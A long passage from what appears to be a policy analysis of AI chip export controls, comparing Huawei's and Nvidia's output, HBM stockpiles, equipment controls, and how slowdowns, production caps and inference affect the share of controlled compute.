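Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia leaves out makers on both sides. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers add to the uncontrolled output, while Google, Amazon and AMD add to the controlled output. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, which would put the Chinese total at 1.1 million H100e in 2026. At the industry's recent growth rate, the controlled makers together would sell about 32 million. With yearly doubling, parity would take 4.9 years instead of 4.7, so the omissions nearly cancel.

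### Huawei's chips and output in 2026

According to Epoch AI's September 2026 report, Huawei is behind in both chip performance and production volume. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, a less precise format.

Manufacturing explains much of this gap. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030. Huawei still plans to double performance in each of its next two generations, mostly by putting more or larger dies in each package. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should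 come close to the B200 that Nvidia launched in late 2024.

Huawei has since brought part of that plan forward. It now intends to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), three quarters ahead of schedule (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950, so Nvidia's lead per chip in 2027 could be about ninefold instead of the 17.5-fold Epoch AI projected. But an earlier launch doesn't necessarily mean more chips, and Peddie reports that Huawei admitted its supply cannot keep up.

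Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Only about one in six of Huawei's chips will use Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR, a slower type of memory common in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
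| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's total chip output for 2026 is uncertain. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to the summary in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That would be about 800,000 chips at two dies per chip. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported 1.5 million chips, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei makes no more than 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

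McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. His high scenario had Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimates he knew of. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, which would make his high scenario more accurate than his middle one. Yet even with two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, Huawei's compute would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

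### How a stockpile delayed the memory controls

The United States announced restrictions on HBM sales to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31, and buyers used the time in between to stock up. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Chinese companies acquired a total of 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Buyers had learned from news reports long before the announcement that restrictions were coming.

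Each Ascend 910C needs eight memory stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks. By its figures, Huawei used about 7.6 million in late 2024 and 2025, which left 2.8 million for 2026. If one chip in five fails in packaging, that is enough for 280,000 chips. Smuggled memory probably reduced Huawei's use of the stockpile in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000.

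Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the rule will have taken about two years to reach its full effect. A stockpile runs down faster when production is growing. A company with three years' supply at its current rate of use will run out in about 1.6 years if its use doubles every year.

A stockpile of parts affects the argument much as a batch of old chips does. The 13 million stacks could support about 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. But that is less than 4% of what the whole industry would sell in 2026 if it kept growing at its recent rate.

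Huawei also stockpiled processors. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it, in violation of export controls. Huawei bought them through a shell company. Many of the chips that seemed to be produced in China in 2024 and 2025 were therefore only designed and assembled there, using parts made in Taiwan and South Korea. Extrapolating from those years would overstate how fast China's own factories have grown.

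In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because China's largest memory maker, CXMT, could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them. They were nearly right about Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI now estimates will support 240,000 chips, but wrong about the total because they had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. The restriction kept HBM scarce, but Huawei partly made up for the shortage by designing a chip that uses slower memory for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's input. Prefill needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

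### What Chinese memory could support

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

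| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute (the product of the two) | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

In this model, China's memory shortage eases quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the total gap only halves in two years. That still means Huawei's output grows about 40% a year relative to Nvidia's. Production from Chinese HBM therefore meets the condition for reversal, though from a tiny base. At that pace, Huawei would match Nvidia's output in 2041.

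Epoch AI also considers two more favorable cases for Huawei.

| Case | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | Just under 4% of 2026 output |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% of 2028 output |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% of 2028 output |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of 2028 output |

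The smuggling case would require more than $40 billion of HBM in one year, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Even with that much smuggled memory, Huawei's output would be about a ninth of Nvidia's.

The 2030 case assumes that Chinese factories process two million wafers of ordinary memory (DRAM) a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Two million a month is more than the whole world was expected to process in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's 257,000 wafers a month to be just under 15% of world production that year, which implies a world total of about 1.7 million.

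The comparison with Nvidia's 2028 output also overstates Huawei's relative output, as Epoch AI recognizes. In Epoch's model, Nvidia's output roughly doubles each year from 2026 to 2028. If it doubled twice more, Nvidia would produce about 400 million H100e in 2030. Huawei's 12–18 million would be 3–4.5% of that, about the same ratio as in 2026.

This case is still the most worrying one for the argument. Huawei's output would rise from 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 to 3–4.5% in 2030, roughly doubling relative to Nvidia's every year. At that rate, it would match Nvidia's between about 2034 and 2036. The rate would be hard to sustain, because the case relies on an 18-fold increase in HBM wafers over four years, and SMIC's supply of logic dies could then become the limit.

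Recent reports on Chinese HBM are mixed. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips may be too high, or some of the memory may be foreign. But CXMT has begun trial production of HBM3E, a more advanced type, and may mass-produce it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products (TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026), though the design would help only if a factory could make it in large numbers.

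### Why Huawei does better on memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. Huawei's 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second and Nvidia's B300 can move 8, so the gap is twofold instead of nearly sevenfold. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips give the same bandwidth per dollar.

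Bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, so a company three or four years behind trails by less in bandwidth than in compute. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would supply 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with 0.5% and 1% of the compute. At that rate, Huawei would match Nvidia's bandwidth less than nine years after 2028, well before it matched Nvidia's compute. For work that depends mainly on bandwidth, such as generating long answers, counting in H100e understates how close China is.

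However, China has not caught up as fast as some might have hoped. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that memory bandwidth could reach parity as soon as the next generation of chips if recent trends continued, though they warned that the new HBM controls might prevent this. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves 22 terabytes a second, more than five times as much as Huawei's 950DT.

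### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Restrictions on chipmaking machines control the flow of chips one step earlier. They also face a stock problem, because existing machines keep running after a ban on new ones. But a fixed set of machines makes roughly the same number of chips each year while world output multiplies. If Chinese production stayed flat and controlled production grew 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of Chinese to controlled production would fall by 60% every year. Restrictions on machines can therefore hold down u, the growth of uncontrolled output, which a ban on selling finished chips to China cannot do.

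Chinese production has grown, partly because the controls have gaps. Patel and colleagues explain that the Netherlands and Japan often take six months to match new US rules, or never match them. Chinese companies use the delay to buy years' worth of machines. Some restricted tools can also reach China through third countries.

Chinese chipmakers can also get around the controls with older machines. ASML can sell some Chinese plants deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer wavelengths than EUV but can still make 7-nanometer-class chips. A factory can also etch a pattern in several passes to get finer lines than the machine can print in one. Huawei has applied for patents on a four-pass version, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The extra steps are expensive. According to an essay published by the Asia Society, SMIC's 5-nanometer-class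 process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield, the share of chips that work.

These workarounds give China a large supply of mediocre logic dies. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Equipment controls have limited the quality of Huawei's processors, but the HBM shortage now does more to limit how many finished chips the company can sell.

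Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI found that export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are much easier to stack than large AI chips. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, the same density of defects leaves only 12% of the largest AI dies usable. A stack needs two good dies, so fewer than 2% of stacks would work if the dies weren't tested first. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack denser layers. Stacking could matter a great deal in the 2030s, but it will probably add little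 to Huawei's AI output before then.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would close some gaps in equipment controls. Its supporters want to add it to the annual defense bill and vote before the holiday recess (葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to match US controls. If they refused, the United States could impose its own rules on their companies' machines, including spare parts and repairs for machines already in China (快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). The limits on repairs could matter most, because they would affect the existing stock of machines as well as new sales.

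The bill depends on cooperation from allies who don't want it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected. The United States can put pressure on ASML, but a lasting refusal by the Dutch or Japanese government would leave a large gap in the controls.

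### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Opponents say the controls push China to build a chip industry that would make them ineffective. 快科技 reports that ASML opposes the MATCH Act on these grounds, arguing that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia argues that Chinese developers have less reason to write software for Huawei's chips if they can buy Nvidia's. In his December 2026 statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Jensen Huang said that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. But he also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

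Opponents have some good evidence. Blablová and Rahman note that Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and that Huang said in May 2025 its share had dropped to 50%. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's annual spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Those purchases also show how many machines the controls let through, so supporters can cite them to argue for stricter rules.

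Software could strengthen Huawei's position over time. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has improved for years because leading AI companies run demanding work on it and expose its problems. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

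A shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a reason to keep trying Huawei's, and each problem they report can make Huawei's CANN software easier for the next user. Huawei described an early version of this process in its 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, saying that customers raised many issues and suggestions after DeepSeek released its models openly. Huawei has since made many parts of CANN open source and reported 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could improve Huawei's real performance faster than its chip specifications suggest, but says the process is still at an early stage because Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can get it.

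The Asia Society essay answers that the controls did not create China's goal of self-sufficiency in chips, which it has pursued since 2014. This is true, but the controls gave Huawei customers that subsidies alone had not. By the estimates behind China's recorded share, Huawei supplied about half of the compute that Chinese companies legally added in 2024 and about nine tenths in 2025. A better answer is that Huawei's supply was still growing more slowly than the world's.

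The gain would also have to be very large to make up for the lost imports. The restrictions and Beijing's own limits together reduced China's share of the world's new compute in 2025 by about six percentage points. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 3–4.5% as much compute as Nvidia if Nvidia kept doubling its output. Even if the controls had caused all of that production, China would have less new compute than it would have had without them, provided that its imports would otherwise have kept pace with world sales.

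The objection is stronger for the 2030s, when China's chip industry could still be expanding. If the controls permanently made Chinese output grow faster than everyone else's, they would eventually be self-defeating.

Looser rules might not prevent this. Beijing held back most of the H200s the United States allowed it to buy in 2026, which suggests that it would protect Huawei's market anyway. Even if Nvidia's argument is right, it supports selling only finished chips, which compete with Huawei's, because selling China HBM or chipmaking machines would help Huawei make more chips.

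### What evidence would decide it

The best test of the memory controls will come in 2027, the first year when Huawei should have almost no stockpile left. If Nvidia's output roughly doubles that year, as in Epoch AI's model, Huawei will need to produce about 1.8 million H100e to keep its 2026 ratio to Nvidia's output. If it does so with Chinese memory, the model badly underestimates what China's factories can make. If it does so with smuggled HBM, better enforcement could still reverse the gain. Engineers can often find out which memory Huawei used by taking chips apart and identifying the manufacturer.

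The most useful signs for the years after 2030 are SMIC's yields on large dies and whether China has a working EUV machine, which Epoch AI does not expect before the end of the decade. Higher yields or a working EUV machine could remove the limit on Huawei's processors just as Chinese HBM becomes plentiful.

The self-sufficiency objection is harder to test because nobody can observe China's industry without the controls. If Chinese toolmakers have gained ground much faster in the types of equipment foreign companies can't sell in China than in those they still can, the controls are probably speeding them up. If they have gained about equally in both, Beijing's own policy is the more likely cause. A large, lasting resumption of Nvidia sales would also help test the objection by showing whether Chinese developers leave Huawei when they have a choice.

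## What happens to the argument if growth slows?

Slower growth would delay when new chips make up most of the stock, but it would rarely prevent it. If makers sold as much compute every year as they did last year, chips sold from today on would make up more than half of the stock after 20 months. Today's chips would remain the majority permanently only if sales fell by more than 37.5% every year and no chips wore out.

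### Slower growth, flat sales and falling sales

People use "slowdown" to mean three things. Suppose a company sold 40 chips two years ago and 100 last year. If it sells 150 this year, its growth has slowed but its sales are still rising. If it sells 100, sales are flat, and if it sells 60, they are falling. In all three cases the total number of working chips goes up, as long as the old ones keep running.

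To compare the cases, set today's stock at 1. After steady growth of 2.5 a year, last year's flow was 0.6 of that. Let s be the factor by which sales change each year from now on. The compute added over the next k years is then:

New compute = 0.6 × (s + s² + … + s^k)

If the old stock of chips is set to 1, the share of new chips is the amount added divided by that amount plus 1. With flat sales, for example, makers add 1.2 times the old stock in two years, so new chips make up 1.2/2.2, or 55%, of the total.

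| Sales from now on | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | New chips reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5 times a year, as now | 60% | 84% | 94% | After 9 months |
| Grow 1.5 times a year | 47% | 69% | 81% | After 13 months |
| Stay flat | 38% | 55% | 64% | After 20 months |
| Fall 40% a year | 26% | 37% | 41% | Never |

The second row is higher than the row for 1.5 in the earlier table of growth factors (33%, 56% and 70%). Those figures are for constant growth of 1.5, where each year's sales are only a third of the stock. Here the slowdown starts from a year in which sales were 60% of the stock, and the factories built during the boom keep producing chips at that level.

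The advantage fades if a control starts late. After three years of flat sales, the stock would be 2.8 and the annual flow would still be 0.6, or 21% of the stock. A control that began then would cover only 18% of the stock after one year and 39% after three, and would take almost five years to cover half. Delaying a control therefore reduces its coverage for longer if growth is about to slow than if growth continues.

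### When old chips keep the majority

If sales fall every year, the new compute approaches a limit. The sum s + s² + s³ + … comes to s/(1 − s) when s is below 1, so all the chips ever sold from now on add up to 0.6 × s/(1 − s). They match the old stock when that equals 1:

0.6 × s = 1 − s, so s = 1/1.6 = 0.625

A factor of 0.625 means sales fall 37.5% a year. In the last row of the table, sales fall slightly faster, and new chips level off at 47% of the stock. If sales fell 30% a year instead, new chips would pass half of the stock in the fourth year and level off at 58%.

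Leakage and uncovered makers reduce this margin. If a control catches 85.5% of new compute, as in the earlier example, new chips have to make up 58% of the stock before controlled chips are a majority. With flat sales, that takes 28 months instead of 20. If sales fall by more than about 30% a year, controlled chips never become a majority.

Spending would also have to fall much faster than compute sales, because each dollar buys more compute over time. From Nvidia's P100 to its H100, computation per dollar improved about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, buyers would have to cut spending by about 61% a year for compute sales to fall by 37.5% a year. If computation per dollar stopped improving, a 37.5% cut in spending would be enough.

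### Retirement works slowly, then all at once

Chip retirement should matter more when growth is slow, but it takes several years to have an effect. After a long boom, 84% of the stock is less than two years old. Few of those chips will wear out soon, but most will later reach the end of their lives within a year or two of each other.

| Share of new chips | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
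| Flat sales, no retirement | 64% | 75% |
| Flat sales, chips last 8 years | 65% | 76% |
| Flat sales, chips last 5 years | 68% | 100% |
| Sales fall 40% a year, no retirement | 41% | 45% |
| Sales fall 40% a year, chips last 8 years | 42% | 47% |
| Sales fall 40% a year, chips last 5 years | 46% | 100% |

Even when sales fall by 40% a year, new chips pass half of the stock in the fourth year if chips last five years, and at the end of the sixth if they last eight. The 37.5% threshold therefore concerns how long old chips can remain the majority while they are in use, and no rate of decline keeps them in the majority forever.

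How long owners keep old chips depends on why growth has slowed. If factories can't make enough new chips, old ones hold their value and owners run them for longer. If demand collapses, rental prices fall and owners switch off the chips that cost most to run. An electricity shortage also leads owners to retire chips sooner, because an owner with a fixed power supply gets more compute by replacing old chips with more efficient new ones.

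Long-term contracts weaken all of these reactions. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under such contracts, so its chips stay in use for several years while new ones arrive.

### How much growth could the power supply support?

The clearest reason to expect a slowdown is electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, double the current level, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) says the figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have already set out.

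That total includes ordinary cloud storage and video streaming, so a projection specific to AI is more useful here. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from earlier in 2026, projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 1.25-fold a year. Its 2030 total for all data centers is slightly lower, at 950 terawatt-hours.

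Compute can grow faster than electricity use, because newer chips do more work with the same power. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled roughly every two and a half to three years, according to IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*. The range for compute depends heavily on whether that pace is the right one to use:

| Compute per unit of electricity | Growth in compute per year | Total growth, 2025 to 2030 |
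|---|---|---|
| Doesn't improve | 1.25-fold | 3-fold |
| Doubles every 3 years | 1.57-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.64-fold | 12-fold |
| Doubles every year | 2.5-fold | 96-fold |

The last row matches the figures for 2025. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% that year, according to the IEA, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute roughly tripled, which would mean that compute per unit of electricity doubled. Some of that increase is probably due to a mismatch between the two sets of data, because many of the chips sold in 2025 were not yet running and AI-focused data centers also contain equipment that Epoch AI doesn't count. A doubling every year until 2030 is hard to believe, so the truth probably lies between the middle rows and the last one.

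The middle rows would mean a sharp slowdown soon, because much of the growth they allow comes in 2026. If the stock grows 2.6-fold that year, it can grow only another 3.7- to 4.6-fold over the next four years, to the end of 2030. Chip sales would then grow by just 4% to 17% a year, which is close to the flat case. Chips sold after 2026 would still make up 73% to 78% of the stock by the end of 2030.

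Construction has so far been much faster than the projection's average. The IEA's satellite tracking found that "AI factories", its term for the most advanced AI data centers, more than tripled in capacity in 18 months, or about 2.1-fold a year. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 such large sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. An H100 draws roughly a kilowatt, including cooling. If efficiency keeps doubling at the IEA's rate, chips installed in 2027 should need a quarter to a third as much power for the same work, so 50 gigawatts could run 150 to 200 million H100e. On the current growth path, makers would sell that many by sometime in 2028. These sites could therefore support fast growth for another year or two, but sustaining it until 2030 would require many more sites.

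Connecting the next sites to the grid will be difficult. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more electricity than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describes bottlenecks with timescales of two to six years, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging.

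Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power. The IEA thinks on-site gas plants with 15 to 27 gigawatts of capacity may supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses, and gas turbines are scarce too. Only about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building.

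A power shortage would probably affect the amount of compute in use before it affected chip sales, because buyers who have already ordered chips may take delivery and store them until a site is ready. A control on production would cover those chips, but while in storage they would not reduce old chips' share of the compute in use.

### Memory, money and spending plans

The memory shortage is the best-documented limit on sales growth over the next year. The IEA expects it to last through at least the end of 2027, in line with Epoch AI's forecast. The shortage can slow growth, but it is no reason to expect sales to fall, because memory makers are still selling everything they can produce. Chip designers also get more compute from each unit of memory over time, as they did between the H200 and the B200, so compute sales could rise even if the memory supply didn't.

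Money could run short more suddenly. The IEA warns that data center investment has outgrown what companies can pay for themselves, so the pace of construction now depends on lenders, investors and their expectations of profit. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but share prices and chip sales can diverge for a while. On November 19, headlines on 东方财富网 reported both a broad slump in GPU shares and quarterly results from Nvidia far above expectations. Buyers had ordered most of the chips sold that quarter before the slump, so those results are weak evidence about 2027.

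Spending forecasts disagree. Bank of America expected data center spending to rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028*, which relied on a Reuters report. That is 1.45-fold annual growth. If compute per dollar kept improving 1.6-fold a year, compute sales would grow 2.3-fold a year, almost as fast as now. If the memory shortage stopped that improvement, they would grow only 1.45-fold.

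This way of converting dollars into compute fits the recent past. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, growing about 1.65-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.6 gives 2.6-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate.

The IEA's figures are much lower. It expects about $4 trillion of data center investment by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, according to 东方财富网. If 2026 alone accounts for $1 trillion, as Bank of America estimated, $3 trillion remains for the next four years, or $750 billion a year, a quarter less than in 2026. This comparison is rough because the two organizations may define data center spending differently. If spending dropped by a quarter and then stayed level, and chips got no cheaper, new chips would be 31% of the stock after one year, 47% after two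 and 57% after three.

The leading AI companies plan to keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These rates can't last unless production speeds up. Both companies have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend on total production. AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year, so a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

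Slower sales growth is therefore the most likely of the three cases over the next few years. Current growth could continue through 2027 if financing holds, but limits on power, memory and money make it harder to sustain after that. Flat sales are plausible toward the end of the decade, and are roughly what the IEA's electricity projection implies if chip efficiency improves at its usual pace.

A financing crisis could make sales fall for a year or two. If they dropped by 60% in one year and then returned to 2.5-fold growth, new chips would be 19% of the stock after the first year, 46% after the second and 70% after the third. They would become the majority a little over a year later than without the crash. Old chips would stay in the majority until they wore out only if sales fell steeply several times, and none of the forecasts comes close to that.

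### Caps and halts on production

Governments could also slow growth on purpose by capping chip production, which would make old chips matter much more than an unplanned slowdown would. A cap keeps the world's compute from growing by blocking the new chips that would otherwise outnumber the old ones. The tighter the cap, the more its success depends on what governments do about existing chips.

| Yearly production allowed | New chips' share after 3 years | Time until new chips reach half |
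|---|---|---|
| As much as last year | 64% | 1.7 years |
| Half as much | 47% | 3.3 years |
| A tenth as much | 15% | 17 years |
| None | 0% | Never |

These figures again leave out chip retirement, which would shorten the wait. But under a strict cap, working chips would become more valuable every year, so their owners would have good reason to keep them running or hide them.

The hidden share of the chip stock also stops shrinking. Under a full halt, the smuggled batch in the earlier example would stay at 5% instead of falling to 0.3%. If declared chips then retire after five years while hidden ones keep running, the hidden share rises to about 8% in the fourth year, just before most of the declared chips retire.

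The compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues discuss has the same weakness because, as they note, it would leave access to existing compute unchanged. To hold the stock's growth to 1.2-fold a year, it would have to keep about two thirds of last year's production off the market in its first year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technologies that would stop training runs above a fixed size. The plan focuses on the supply chain, with production quotas, export controls and limits built into the hardware. The measures that could apply to existing chips are a global registry, location checks after sale, and penalties such as seizing illicit chips or fining data centers.

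They consider quotas, built-in limits and a registry all necessary, but the first two are weak controls on old chips. Quotas have no effect on chips already sold, and built-in limits would require owners to modify their hardware. Controlling old chips would therefore depend mostly on the registry, which can only list chips that owners declare or investigators find.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives existing chips a much larger role. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China find existing chips and gather them in monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would search for chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, short-notice inspections and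 whistleblower tips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The limit of 16 is low because the draft also sets a low limit on training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but nine days to reach 10²². A hidden cluster of 2,048 H800s, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, could reach 10²⁴ in about a week.

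A halt also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose might have to last for decades, which would give the owner of a small hidden cluster many chances to train a forbidden model before the chips failed. Partly for this reason, they would restrict research into better algorithms, which would let the same chips produce more capable AI.

A government that wanted both controls on new chips and a cap on production would have to choose which to impose first. If it required security features in every new chip and capped production three years later, chips without those features would be only 6% of the stock, assuming the stock grew 2.5-fold each year. If it capped production first, they would be nearly all of the stock. But the features don't exist yet, and waiting three years to cap production would let the stock grow almost sixteenfold,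 which supporters of a halt want to prevent.

Political conditions partly offset this problem, because any group of countries strong enough to stop production at TSMC could probably also make large companies declare their chips. Five American companies own most of the old stock, so the hard part would be finding the small share that other owners were already hiding.

### A slowdown combined with rising uncontrolled output

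A slowdown could weaken the argument most if it affects only controlled makers. Suppose uncontrolled makers supply 3% of new compute and double their output every year, a little faster than the 1.7-fold growth estimated for Huawei in 2026. Suppose also that no controlled chips leak, no chips retire and none of today's stock is controlled.

| Controlled chips' share of the stock | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
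|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled production grows 2.5-fold a year | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Controlled production stays flat | 58% | 58% | 42% |

Uncontrolled output is the same in both rows. In the first row, it grows more slowly than controlled output and never catches up. In the second row, it matches controlled output after five years. The controlled share there peaks at about 60% in the fourth year and falls below half in the seventh.

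The cause of the slowdown therefore matters as much as its size. A financing crisis in the United States, or a production cap that China didn't join, could lead to the outcome in the second row. A worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment might instead slow both groups. If uncontrolled output also stayed flat, it would remain at 3% of new compute, and the controlled share would reach 78% after seven years.

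## Does the argument hold for inference and test-time compute?

The argument holds for large-scale AI services, where new chips outperform old ones by more than their rated speeds suggest. It is weaker for long reasoning on a few problems, and the controls give little protection against small deployments because old chips are good enough for them.

### Why old chips might count for more

A frontier training run divides one calculation among tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A slow chip holds up the others, so developers prefer large clusters of identical recent chips. Inference is easier to divide. Each server can run its own copy of a model and answer its own users without communicating with the other copies, so chips of different ages in different cities can all contribute.

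Somala argues in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, that this matters for China. Many Chinese companies bought chips in 2023 to train their own models, then gave up on training. An Alibaba Cloud researcher observed that many of the country's advertised 10,000-chip clusters were really unconnected chips in several places. Such chips are of little use for training frontier models, but they can run finished ones.

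Inference has also become a source of capability. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more test-time compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, and it can run on different machines from those that update the model. Demand for inference has grown fast enough to offset falling prices. After adjusting for model quality, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that inference prices fell by about half in a year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

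Inference can use the whole stock of chips, so the influence of old chips depends on how much inference they can do. If only the newest training clusters mattered, old chips would have even less influence than their share of H100e suggests.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

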